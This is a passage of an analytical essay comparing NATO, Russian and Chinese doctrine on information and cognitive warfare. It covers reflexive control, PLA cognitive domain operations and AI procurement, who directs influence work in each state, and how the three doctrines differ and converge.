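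Ionov also accepted that the method could fail. The enemy may discover the attempt and start a counter-operation, and coalitions are harder to steer because their members think differently and have different goals. Colonel S. Leonenko, another theorist Thomas discusses, thought computers would make reflexive control harder because they help the target process data and recognize deception. Computers offer a headquarters less protection if the attacker can study and mislead its software.

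Reflexive control theory is clearer as a plan than as an explanation of past events. Thomas offers the 1995 bombing of a Sarajevo market as a Russian example. A Russian colonel there, Andrei Demurenko, believed someone had staged the incident to mislead decision-makers. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later found that Bosnian Serb forces had fired the mortar shell. Some Russians also describe the American missile defence programme of the 1980s as reflexive control that tricked Moscow into ruinous spending. Almost any damaging decision can look afterwards like something the enemy arranged. Showing that it was reflexive control requires evidence of the enemy's plan and of what the victim would have done otherwise.

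### Mental war and the military journals

In March 2021 Andrei Ilnitsky, then an adviser to defence minister Sergei Shoigu, accused the United States in a magazine interview of waging a "mental war" against Russia. He said that classical war destroys an enemy's troops, cyberwar destroys its infrastructure, and mental war changes how a society understands itself. The damage from mental war, he argued, becomes visible only after a generation, when nobody can undo it. He developed the argument later that year in *Military Thought*, the Defence Ministry's journal.

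Like the definition of cognitive warfare that Korobeynikov and colleagues proposed, this idea centres on a society's values and identity, but it is even harder to test. If the harm takes a generation to appear, no evidence available today can count against the claim. Meanwhile, officials can present a teenager's taste in foreign music or a historian's politically inconvenient book as enemy action.

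Mental war is an adviser's argument that Russia has not made official doctrine. The National Security Strategy that Putin signed in July 2021 warns of psychological sabotage and the loss of "cultural sovereignty" without using Ilnitsky's phrase. Western writers sometimes confuse published arguments with doctrine. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security* (2026) links a Russian proposal to restrict foreign AI systems to a "military doctrine" that it finds in articles from military publications. Those articles show what officers may argue in print under the ministry's name, but they aren't evidence that the General Staff has adopted their views. The underlying worry about values is official, though, and appears in the doctrines of both 2014 and 2016.

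The journals are also more radical than the doctrine. *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare* (Bugayova and Stepanenko, 2025) cites Russian military writers who argued that every activity, including combat, should aim at an informational effect. The 2014 Military Doctrine contains no such requirement and treats informational measures as one instrument among several.

### Who directs the work?

Under Russia's 2016 information security doctrine, the president determines the structure of the information security system, and the mass media are among its participants. The doctrine does not name who runs influence campaigns abroad. Most of what outsiders know about that comes from foreign governments' sanctions and indictments, which are accusations by interested parties and probably reveal more about careless operators than about good ones.

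Political direction seems to come mainly from the presidential administration, the Kremlin's staff office. In 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned Alexei Gromov, a first deputy chief of staff there, for leading the Kremlin's use of its media. In 2024 the US Justice Department alleged that Sergei Kiriyenko, who held the same rank, directed several contractors, including the Social Design Agency.

Military intelligence, still widely known as the GRU, handles both sides of information confrontation. Some of its officers break into networks, and others write and place stories. The foreign intelligence service (SVR) and the domestic security service (FSB) also run their own influence operations. In announcing its 2021 sanctions, the US Treasury linked the website InfoRos to the GRU, the Strategic Culture Foundation to the SVR, and the sites SouthFront and NewsFront to the FSB. If the Treasury was right,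 three services were running separate outlets with much the same anti-Western message.

State media such as RT, Sputnik and the news agency TASS work mostly in the open. Bugayova and Stepanenko describe how TASS reopened foreign branches in 2013 and 2014 and how the three organisations sought partnerships with foreign media. But the US State Department said in 2024 that the Russian government had placed a unit with cyber capabilities and intelligence ties inside RT.

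Contractors give the state extra staff and some deniability. The best known was Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with large state catering contracts, who admitted in 2023 to founding the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans online. Contractors who want their contracts renewed also have a reason to exaggerate the size of their audiences and the alarm they cause in the West, so their leaked boasts are weak evidence of real influence.

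### Is there one strategy?

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, holds that Russia uses an "explicit and elaborate" theory of reflexive control to make opponents choose actions that serve Moscow. ISW analysts Bugayova and Stepanenko make the fullest case for this view, arguing that Putin's aims have barely changed but Russia lacks the strength to achieve them by force. In June 2025 they calculated that Russian troops would need more than a century to take the rest of Ukraine at their pace at the time. In their account, the Kremlin therefore tries to persuade others to stop resisting by convincing them of premises such as the inevitability of Russian victory. A government that accepts this premise may decide by itself that further aid to Ukraine is pointless.

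This account explains why the same claims return for years. Bugayova and Stepanenko trace Russian stories about separatism in Ukraine to 2004, a decade before Russia used them to support its seizure of territory. They also report that Russian troops who occupied Kherson in 2022 took over the television tower and began broadcasting immediately, which suggests preparation. The separatism case is less clear, because a government could reuse old stories whether it was following a long-term plan or improvising.

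Mark Galeotti, a British historian of Russia's security services, sees much more improvisation. *Controlling Chaos* (2017), which he wrote for the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes officials, spies and businesspeople who guess what the Kremlin would like, try something, and hope for a reward if it works. The presidential administration adopts some of these ventures and coordinates the most important, but many are opportunistic and some contradict each other. The services also compete with each other. When the security company CrowdStrike investigated the 2016 break-in at the Democratic National Committee, it found two Russian intelligence groups in the network and no sign that either knew about the other.

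In 2013 Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, published an article on the growing role of non-military methods in conflict. He was mostly describing how the West, in Russian eyes, had brought about the Arab Spring. Galeotti called the article "the Gerasimov doctrine", and Western officials and journalists soon read too much into it, citing it as Russia's blueprint for hybrid war. Galeotti publicly apologised for the phrase in 2018.

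Bugayova and Stepanenko, the ISW analysts, write that Russian operations regularly fail, backfire or succeed only in part. For example, Russia denied the massacre of civilians at Bucha in 2022 but still faced wide condemnation and apparently larger Western arms deliveries. Admitting this makes their account more believable but also harder to disprove. If we count successes as evidence of the strategy and failures only as evidence of its limits, we cannot tell from results alone whether a strategy existed.

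Internal documents are better evidence, and they support both sides to some extent. The Justice Department's 2024 filing quoted a contractor's notes of meetings with presidential administration officials, which is strong evidence that the campaign was centrally directed, but not that every website and troll account was. The Kremlin probably sets fairly stable aims, plans some campaigns closely, and lets competing agencies and contractors improvise the rest. The contradictory stories about Salisbury fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a precise exercise in reflexive control, which would have required a particular decision that Russia wanted its target to make.

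The difference matters to an officer who has to respond. Bugayova and Stepanenko advise governments to ignore most individual falsehoods and ask which premise Moscow wants them to accept and which decision would follow from it. This is good advice for a campaign the Kremlin has planned, but if a contractor posted the story to fill a monthly quota, analysts who follow it will infer an intention that nobody in Moscow had.

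## What does Chinese doctrine say?

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and its officers treat influencing soldiers and civilians as part of the Party's political work. The oldest framework they still use, the "three warfares", dates from the early 2000s. Since the late 2010s they have written more about cognitive domain operations, which pursue similar aims with newer technology. Both are now part of a larger programme for "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps commanders understand a battle and make decisions.

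The PLA keeps its operational doctrine secret, so outsiders cannot read a Chinese counterpart to NATO's AJP-10.1. They rely on regulations and official textbooks, which carry some authority, and on articles in military newspapers and journals, which mostly show what individual officers think.

### The three warfares and political work

The PLA added the three warfares to its political work regulations in 2003, which gives them firmer official standing than most later ideas. Public opinion warfare means using the media to win support at home and abroad. Psychological warfare means weakening an enemy's will and judgement. Legal warfare means using laws and legal arguments to justify China's actions and make an opponent's look illegitimate.

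Political work is how the Party controls its army. A political commissar serves alongside the commander, oversees ideological training and personnel, and shares responsibility for important decisions. Because the message must be acceptable to the Party, a commander cannot leave the three warfares to a media team. In RAND testimony titled *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) describes keeping the Party in power as the PLA's first priority. PLA researchers often attribute the idea of fighting over minds to the United States, but their own interest owes much to the Party's fear that foreign information could turn Chinese citizens against it. The Arab Spring, when protesters used social media to organise against authoritarian governments, increased that fear.

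Before a war over Taiwan, a commander following the three warfares is supposed to persuade people on the island that resistance is pointless, and people elsewhere that the matter is China's own business. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that a Taiwanese research group calls the first message "Taiwan defeatism". During a war, the commander would have to justify the attack, urge Taiwanese units to surrender, and discourage other countries from helping them.

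China previewed this doctrine on a small scale in its Joint Sword exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), accounts based in China impersonated Taiwanese officials online, and drones dropped leaflets warning against resistance on Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island near the Chinese coast. The Chinese coast guard published a picture of a red heart drawn around Taiwan on the day its ships encircled the island. The leaflets were psychological warfare, and the picture was aimed at public opinion. The patrol was arguably legal warfare, since a coast guard enforces the law in waters its government claims.

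### From the three warfares to the cognitive domain

According to *China and Cognitive Warfare*, an overview by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, Chinese military academics were writing about "national cognitive security" in 2013 and "mind superiority" in 2014. By the late 2010s, a group of PLA researchers had divided war into physical, information and cognitive domains. They reasoned that unless one side destroys the other completely, a war ends when somebody decides to stop fighting. If that decision wins the war, a commander should plan every strike and broadcast around it.

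An article in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, calls the cognitive domain "the ultimate domain" of competition between great powers, as translated in Chinascope's *PLA*. The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, republished the article in June 2020, so someone senior presumably found it acceptable. But Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the group's view was not yet official. A 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University lists space, computer networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence as new domains, but not cognition. The PLA's official dictionary doesn't define the cognitive terms either, though this is weaker evidence because the latest edition came out in 2011, before they were popular.

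Cognitive domain operations have more standing than the theory behind them. Beauchamp-Mustafaga calls them the PLA's main concept for online influence, and the Pentagon describes them as combining psychological warfare and cyber operations. The idea originally concerned influencing enemy commanders in wartime. Jamestown Foundation's *Cognitive Domain Operations* explained in 2019 that PLA writers had extended it to whole societies in peacetime because social media had made those societies easy to reach.

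The PLA divides the concept into four kinds of work:

- **Reading the brain:** finding out how other people think.
- **Controlling the brain:** influencing what an opponent thinks and does.
- **Resembling the brain:** designing better computers on the model of the human brain.
- **Strengthening the brain:** improving the thinking and performance of China's own forces.

A commander preparing for a war over Taiwan would mostly be learning which groups distrust the government or the United States, and giving them more reasons to. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) describes a rumour from December 2021 that Washington would move Taiwan's chip industry to America and then abandon the island. The rumour started in Taiwan. Media groups with links to the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party body that cultivates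 allies outside the Party, then published exaggerated versions accusing Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party of selling the industry off. In a crisis, the PLA would also try to confuse Taiwanese leaders and keep American forces out.

Political control limits inventiveness. Even covert Chinese posts seem to stay within the Party's talking points, but a language model may stray from them. Chinese experts have reported that ChatGPT answered "China" when they asked where COVID-19 came from. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggests that officers may avoid such tools for fear of trouble at home, or spend time building politically reliable models that perform less well.

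### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a progression from mechanisation to "informatization" (the use of networks and data) and then to "intelligentization" (the use of AI and other emerging technologies). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains how this official policy fits the PLA's theory of war. The PLA plans to paralyse an enemy by hitting the communications, sensors and command posts that connect its forces, and AI is supposed to help find the weak points.

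Before a war, a commander would need to collect large amounts of data about Taiwanese and American forces and test software on it. Once fighting began, the software would combine reports from many sensors, identify targets and shorten the time between seeing something and acting on it. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA sees these decision support systems partly as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps.

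Most of this has little to do with persuasion. Cognitive domain operations connect the two programmes, since Beauchamp-Mustafaga reads them as an attempt to update the three warfares for an age of AI. The same kind of software that predicts a ship's course could, in principle, predict how a rumour will spread.

### A plan for breaking Taipei's will

The most detailed example of how the parts of this doctrine might be combined comes from a March 2025 article in *Military Art*, a journal that the PLA circulates only within the military. *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026) describes the article, which is about "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare". The article never mentions Taipei, but it discusses seizing a city while guarding against intervention by "the strong enemy", which Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga take to mean the United States.

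The Chinese officers propose blockading the city, striking precise targets and mounting cognitive attacks. The blockade would keep out supplies and information, with jamming and cyberattacks on news networks and social media as well as strikes on communication hubs. Drones, artillery and special forces would then attack commanders, airport runways, electrical substations and sewage plants. The officers would spare power plants, reservoirs and air traffic control towers because an occupying force would need them. They would use propaganda to tell residents that Beijing's cause was just and that their own leaders were corrupt. They would also use algorithms to send deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) and separate messages to soldiers and civilians. The officers hope that the city would surrender without a full occupation.

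The plan relies on platforms such as Facebook and TikTok to carry the messages, but the blockade is supposed to disrupt social media and cut the city off. A commander could try to send the messages before cutting the city off, or leave a few channels open, but people in a blacked-out city would watch few videos. The plan also needs civilian media to work closely with the military, and Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga point out that China has not yet demonstrated such coordination.

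Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga say that the article is not doctrine. They take it seriously because the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, oversees the journal, and because two of the three authors they name work at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's top research institution. The article also follows an official strategy, "national total war", under which civilian institutions are meant to build up capabilities in peacetime that leaders can use in a war. Evidence that the PLA had adopted the article's plan would have to come from later exercises or investments.

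PLA analysts base some of their confidence in cognitive attack on a doubtful reading of the war in Ukraine. Early in the war, American officials said publicly that it would probably end quickly. Some Chinese analysts now call these statements a "cognitive smoke bomb" that Washington used to make Russia underestimate the Ukrainians. A simpler explanation is that the officials were wrong. If Chinese planners mistake bad forecasts for successful deception, they will probably overestimate what deception can do.

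### Who does the work since the 2024 reform?

From the end of 2015, the Strategic Support Force held most of the PLA's space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units. Its Network Systems Department reportedly took over Base 311. Jamestown Foundation's *A Disturbance in the Force* describes the unit as focused on psychological operations against Taiwan, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga calls it the only PLA operational unit known to specialise in influence operations. In 2018, Base 311 researchers published an article on the equipment they would need for cognitive domain operations that referred to social media platforms popular in Taiwan. They also wrote guides to blending into Facebook groups. Taiwan's government accused the Strategic Support Force of interfering in the 2018 local elections but published no specific evidence.

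On 19 April 2024 Beijing abolished the Strategic Support Force and divided its work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, all directly under the Central Military Commission. The defence ministry presented this as an improvement to the PLA's structure, according to CNA's *PLA Update* (2024). The Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025) suggests that inefficiency in the old force may also have been a reason, and mentions the disappearance of the force's former commander, Ju Qiansheng, amid corruption scandals across the PLA.

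Responsibility for psychological warfare seems to have moved to the Cyberspace Force. *The Cyberspace Force* (Costello, 2025) reconstructs its organisation from recruitment notices, procurement documents and academic research. Five regional bases collect technical intelligence for the PLA's theatre commands. A Cyberspace Operations Base in Beijing handles cyberattack, electronic warfare, psychological warfare and related research for the whole country. Costello identifies the units that do the cyber, electronic and research work, but not the one that does psychological warfare, so Base 311's exact place in the new structure is uncertain. In July 2026, Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga still referred to Base 311 as the PLA's main influence unit.

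Putting psychological warfare beside hacking lets a team that steals a politician's emails pass them straight to a team that knows how to use them. It may also give the Central Military Commission closer control of both.

The PLA is one of many organisations that try to influence Taiwan. The Party's Propaganda Department, the United Front Work Department, the foreign ministry, and the ministries for state and public security probably all take part. Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, said in January 2026 that Beijing had also enlisted technology and marketing companies (Fang, 2026, *China Employs 'Government-Civilian Partnership' in Cognitive Warfare Targeting Taiwan, Report Says*). Analysts therefore cannot assume that the PLA is running any given network of fake accounts.

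### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement documents are better evidence than officers' articles because someone has set aside money for what they request. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between 1 January 2023 and 31 December 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, then read a large share themselves and checked the relevant ones against the Chinese text. The requests range from robots to virtual reality, and the study does not count how many concerned influence.

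One request was for an "intelligent deepfake system". It would gather public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library of fakes, replace the faces or heads of people in videos, and generate artificial scenes with sound. Another was for software to detect such fakes, with four detection models and three sets of test data. Some requests were for domestic use, including portable deepfake systems that the PLA wanted for Tibet. One document listed such systems alongside translation loudspeakers and drones for public announcements.

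Other requests concerned psychological targeting. One was for a language model that would collect "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse possible targets in depth. Another was for a simulator of social engineering, which means psychologically manipulating people into revealing secrets or breaking security rules. A third was for a platform that would map online communities and their hierarchies, then show operators how information spreads and opinion changes.

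The languages covered by PLA translation research suggest ambitions beyond Taiwan. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith (2024) found in *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions* that this research could support operations almost anywhere, including in other authoritarian states.

A request shows what the buyer wanted, but not whether a company delivered it or whether it worked. Many of the contracts had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was experimenting. Other researchers cannot easily check the requests, because the documents are no longer online and the study withholds references to individual requests as sensitive. The study also does not cover classified projects, which could be more advanced or quite different. Still, the requests show that parts of the PLA were at least trying to buy generative AI, which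 produces text, images or sound. In February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga had found no direct evidence that the PLA was adopting it for influence operations.

### How much of this has become practice?

US official assessments have become more specific. In 2022 the Pentagon reported that the PLA saw AI as an important aid to psychological warfare, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon report warns that China may wield AI* (2022). Its December 2025 report says that an online network known as Spamouflage "almost certainly" used AI-generated content against targets in Europe, Japan and the Philippines, and that in August 2024 its accounts tried to spread a deepfake of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., taking drugs. But the report links Spamouflage to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. The evidence that the Chinese state uses AI in this way is therefore much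 stronger than the evidence that the PLA does.

Taiwanese assessments rely heavily on counts. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that in April 2026 the National Security Bureau detected 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 disputed messages, some of them made with AI. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in May, the bureau identified nearly 100 accounts and more than 9,000 messages. These counts indicate a lot of activity, but not who ordered it or whether it changed anyone's mind. The bureau answers to the government that the messages attack, which gives it a reason to look hard for them and perhaps to include doubtful cases.

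Koichiro Takagi thinks outsiders pay too much attention to "mind control" in Chinese cognitive warfare. In *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, Takagi (2026) treats the main question as whether the PLA has built AI into its planning well enough to make decisions faster and disrupt the enemy's. Takagi examined military theory essays in the *PLA Daily* from 2023 and 2024 and found that they focused mostly on practical uses of AI, such as decision support, battlefield awareness and unmanned weapons. When officers discussed cognitive operations, they mostly meant persuading large numbers of people. Ideas for intimidating or directly manipulating senior leaders remained largely theoretical.

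In *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, Gershaneck (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that the Party does seek "mind control" as part of a totalitarian system meant to let it rule without opposition. The disagreement is partly about words, because Gershaneck describes what the Party wants while Takagi asks what the PLA can do. The Party may want far more control than the PLA can provide.

Takagi has the better case on capability. The procurement requests fit Takagi's view fairly well, since many are for decision support and targeting. But the essays come from a public newspaper and stop at the end of 2024. The March 2025 article in *Military Art*, a restricted journal where officers can be franker, gives cognitive attack a leading role. One article does not overturn a survey of many, but it is a reason to expect more private interest in cognitive attack than the newspaper shows.

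Claims about brain science are the weakest part of the case for "mind control". In 2017 Major General He Fuchu predicted that "the human brain will become a new combat space". Landoni's *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited* reports that some people in the PLA once dismissed such ideas as the hobby of a few enthusiasts, but that more military universities and state-funded laboratories now work on them. Researchers at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences have used scans and electrodes to record brain activity, and have put implants in primates. Other military institutions have reportedly steered drones with signals from a person's brain.

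This is real research, but steering a drone by thought requires a willing user wearing the right equipment, which is very different from changing the beliefs of a commander in Taipei. Some PLA authors also want to build computer models of how a particular person processes and reacts to a message. Such models would be more useful to a propagandist, but Landoni, drawing on a RAND study, notes that China's abilities here are uncertain and may be limited. "Controlling the brain" can also mean something fairly ordinary, as in Beauchamp-Mustafaga's practical example of the PLA's interest in weapons like the American Active Denial System, which heats people's skin until they move away.

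## Where do the three doctrines differ?

NATO, Russian and Chinese texts all treat the contest over what people believe as continuing in peacetime and give armed forces a part in it. They differ mainly over which audiences a force may address, whether it may lie to them, how the state treats its own citizens, and who can stop an operation.

The table compares published positions, not conduct. NATO has published far more than Russia or China. Its column draws on approved staff doctrine, while Russia's draws on political documents and the Defence Ministry's short 2011 paper, and China's mostly on articles by officers. A gap under Russia or China may only mean that the rule is secret, and a bold statement under China may be one officer's opinion.

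| Question | NATO | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the contest begin? | In peacetime; it is already under way | In peacetime; it is permanent | In peacetime, partly to prepare for a war |
| Are peace and war separate? | One continuum, but authority to act changes along it | Activity continues in both; peacetime action needs the president's decision | Officers describe a single contest across both |
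| Who may be targeted? | Adversaries and any other audience the North Atlantic Council approves | No public list | Officers name leaders, soldiers, elites and the general public |
| May a force deceive civilians? | Public affairs staff must be truthful; two doctrine writers would limit deception to military opponents | No clear public rule | Officers list deepfakes and false information among the tools |
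| How does the state treat its own population? | Military information activities do not extend to managing civilian debate | The state protects "traditional values" and regulates the information sphere | The Party guides opinion and keeps out hostile ideas |
| Who gives orders? | Commanders, within limits set by consensus of the member governments | The president, with several services and contractors below | The Party, through the Central Military Commission and civilian bodies |
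| What is AI for? | Monitoring and staff assistance, mostly still in research | A foreign threat to values, and a national technology to build | Faster decisions, better targeting and the production of messages |

### Timing and targets

NATO's senior doctrine publication, AJP-01 of 2022, describes a "continuum of competition" in which rivals constantly pressure the alliance's cohesion. Russia's 2011 paper applies to peace and war, and to both preparing and conducting operations. In the *PLA Daily* in 2022, Liu Shuguang called cognitive domain operations a contest of consciousness and thinking in both peacetime and wartime. *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴* (Naganuma 2025), a Japanese study of such articles, finds that their writers want to make an opponent submit without a fight, or to guarantee victory after a small one. Chinese officers therefore tie peacetime influence to a military victory more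 closely than NATO does.

Vavríková (2026), in *Shaping Strategic Decision-Making Without Force*, sharply contrasts NATO with Russia. In this account, NATO treats the information environment as the setting for operations, while Russia treats it as a permanent field of confrontation and a weapon. Russia can then influence how allied governments perceive risk and cost until they deter themselves, and NATO responds late. The contrast is real but probably too neat, because Vavríková compares NATO's staff manuals with Russian strategy documents and the writings of military theorists, and theoretical writing in any country tends to be bolder than manuals. The 2011 paper also separates peace from war, at least in whose signature is required.

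NATO approves targets through a procedure and has no list of protected groups, so civilians can be an approved audience. Chinese officers' lists of targets are broader and mention no approval process, but they come from a newspaper article, which would not normally describe one. Russia's 2011 definition of information war includes influencing whole populations, but it describes what states do to each other and doesn't authorize it.

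NATO's rules on deception are less complete than its reputation suggests. Its public affairs officers must tell the truth, but limiting deception to military opponents is still only a proposal by Krewson and Clarke. Ukraine's deception of Russian forces before its Kharkiv offensive in 2022 is an example of the kind they would allow.

### Citizens, command and machines

The doctrines differ most in how they treat a country's own citizens. In Vavríková's reading, NATO's Info Ops doctrine makes the armed forces responsible for protecting their own data, networks and decisions, but not for the wider civilian debate. Russia's 2016 information security doctrine, by contrast, includes social relations that the state regulates in the information sphere. Kamusella finds that it aims both to guard "public consciousness" and approved history at home and to shape audiences abroad.

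Oiso (2026), in *「対中認知戦」を巡る中国の脅威認識②*, a study by a Japanese air force officer, shows that China's 2025 white paper on national security goes further. It puts "political security" at the centre of all national security, which means above all keeping the Communist Party in power. Ideology is one of the things to defend. Two Chinese scholars disagree about how to defend it, though neither questions the aim. Chen Kun of Harbin Engineering University wants the state to monitor the internet, cut off information and remove problematic ideas. Chen Xuqing of Minzu University warns that excessive control creates risks of its own and thinks better living standards do more for stability.

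In NATO, any of the 32 member governments can block an operation. In Russia, the Security Council picks medium-term priorities for information security and the government's doctrine provides for a yearly report to the president, but competing services and contractors do much of the work. Naganuma contrasts Russia and China mainly on how they organise this work. Russia relies on its intelligence services, former security officials and rich businesspeople, whereas the Chinese Communist Party has branches inside agencies and companies, so one organisation may run open and covert influence at the same time. In October 2023, the party leadership of China's state broadcaster called for a stronger ability to win "cognitive war", which Naganuma describes as a rare public use of the phrase by an official body.

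AI is more central to Chinese writing than to NATO's or Russia's. Landoni stresses that PLA authors want to combine the commander's judgement with the machine's speed, not replace the commander. NATO's research also keeps people in charge, so the two differ less over human control than over how much they expect AI to change war. Russian officials talk about AI partly as a carrier of foreign morality. Varfolomeeva reports in *AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, said in 2024 that ChatGPT and Russia's GigaChat rest on different understandings of good and evil. In March 2026 Russia proposed restrictions on foreign AI systems, citing traditional values.

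### Rules on paper and conduct

Russian operators have meanwhile used a foreign system, ChatGPT, abroad. Varfolomeeva cites OpenAI's finding that a network linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin military blog, used it to write in Russian, English and Spanish for audiences in Africa and elsewhere. Russia has similarly slowed the messaging service Telegram at home, while channels that copy the state broadcaster RT use it to reach Europeans. Varfolomeeva sees one design behind this pattern, but allows that agencies with the same assumptions could have produced it without a central plan.

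The American politician Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 offers a check on the Chinese officers' articles. Taiwan's defence ministry counted 272 pieces of false information from the Chinese side between 1 August and midday on 8 August, 31 before the PLA's exercises began and 241 during them. Nearly half aimed to upset soldiers and civilians. Most came from anonymous accounts, so the count does not show what the PLA did. A photograph published openly by the PLA's Eastern Theatre Command is better evidence. It showed a Chinese sailor watching a Taiwanese frigate, apparently close to the island's coast. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found signs of altered or combined images, and Taiwan's navy called the claim false. If they were right, a Chinese military command deceived civilians under its own name.

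Democracies have broken their own stated standards too. In 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against China's Sinovac vaccine. This was not a NATO operation, but it deceived civilians in an allied country about their health in peacetime. Published rules did not prevent the campaign, but they make it easier for legislators and reporters to call it a violation, and a free press makes exposure more likely. The number of known cases is therefore a poor basis for ranking the three. Secrecy hides more of what Russia and China do, while their rivals' intelligence services have a motive to publicise whatever they find.

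### Each side describes itself as the defender

The doctrines have come to mirror each other because each side presents its own programme as an answer to the other's.

Krewson writes that NATO needs its Concept because adversaries "are deliberately targeting the Alliance's ability to think, decide, and act". The Robert Lansing Institute quotes Russian Security Council aide Dmitry Gribkov on the "destructive information-technical influence" of Western technology. Ilnitsky's "mental war" covers the psychological side of the same complaint. China's state news agency, Xinhua (2025), summarises a report by its own think tank on the "colonization of the mind". According to the report, Washington has "further escalated cognitive warfare, exploiting artificial intelligence to manipulate the flow of information".

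According to Oiso, the Chinese report claims that the United States moved from propaganda after the Second World War to controlling information in the 1970s, spreading its values in the 2000s and, since the 2010s, trying to change how people think. Non-governmental organisations supposedly act as a semi-public arm of the United States. Chinese academic articles on American cognitive warfare against China became more common from about 2022.

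American and Chinese scholars even disagree about whose idea cognitive warfare was. In Small Wars Journal's *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (2025), the American defence scholar Frank Hoffman credits the PLA with introducing it more than a decade ago. The Chinese scholars Guo Yonghu and Zhang Hanyu, in a 2023 article that Crain translated in *America’s Cognitive Warfare Against China*, present it as a weapon that Washington has raised to the level of physical combat, although they trace its roots to Sun Tzu and Clausewitz. The English phrase is older than either account suggests. Naganuma found "cognitive war" in the title of a 1998 book from the US Air Force's university press, but it did not catch on then.

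Both sides also apply the charge of cognitive warfare to harm that has other causes. Guo and Zhang blame American infiltration for consumerism and the worship of money in China, but Oiso points out that they show no causal link. A March 2026 essay in Small Wars Journal lists the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover among Russia's cognitive campaigns. An attack that stops a factory does mainly economic damage, and calling it cognitive requires an assumption about the attacker's purpose. A charge this broad can also serve to dismiss criticism. Guo and Zhang call reports of forced labour in Xinjiang an American fabrication, although the UN human rights office described serious abuses there in 2022.

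*Russian Information Warfare*, an Iranian study, explains the symmetry through the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which then takes steps of its own. It concludes that Russian campaigns are best understood as a defensive counter-narrative that grew out of a long fear of encirclement. The study makes a good case that Russian officials believe they are under siege. But a government can sincerely feel threatened and still attack, and the study does little to show whether stealing a foreign party's emails was a proportionate defence. Leaders may also find the belief convenient. Jamestown Foundation's *Decoding Beijing's 'Colonization of the Mind' Narrative* notes that blaming foreign forces spares Beijing from looking for causes in how it governs.

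### Are the doctrines converging?

The three doctrines are converging on the view that the contest never stops, that the effect on a decision matters more than the message, and that machines are both tools and targets. Krewson and Clarke write that Russia and China already organise around effects on the mind, and ask whether NATO will do so as deliberately. *"Cognitive Warfare" fails the cognitive test*, a reply to Hoffman, asks why the United States should model its efforts on those of its adversaries.

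The three doctrines converge much less on limits. NATO has not adopted the standing peacetime authority that Krewson and Clarke want, and neither Russia nor China has moved towards giving up influence over its own public's beliefs. Naganuma contrasted China's strict internet controls with Russia's mix of tightly controlled state media and a fairly free Telegram, but Russia's recent restrictions on Telegram have narrowed that gap.

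Countries can have similar ideas without copying each other. Borrowing should leave traces, such as a citation, a translated term or an unusual classification that appears in one country soon after another has published it. Ideas developed independently should have a local history that predates contact. The resemblance could also come from a shared earlier source or a new technology.

American influence on China's doctrine is the best documented. On 26 August 2003 the *PLA Daily* published an article on the cognitive domain that discussed network-centric warfare, the American idea of linking sensors, commanders and weapons so that they share the same view of the battlefield. American writers on network-centric warfare divided war into physical, information, cognitive and social domains, and PLA authors still use versions of this scheme. In its 2019 article, the Jamestown Foundation named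 the US military's emphasis on the cognitive domain as a main inspiration for the PLA's concept. Oiso links a 2014 Chinese book on "brain control" to American advances in neuroscience, and the PLA sceptics whom Landoni mentions thought it recycled ideas that Americans had abandoned.

Reflexive control is the clearest case of independent development, since Lefebvre worked on it decades before network-centric warfare existed. Naganuma finds no comparable scientific theory in China. If PLA officers had borrowed heavily from Moscow, their articles would probably contain Lefebvre's "filter" or the degrees of reflex. Russians do read Chinese work on the subject, though that doesn't mean they adopt its ideas. *China's Anti-Western Narrative* (Stepaniuk, 2026), for example, analyses the Xinhua report for the Russian Academy of Sciences.

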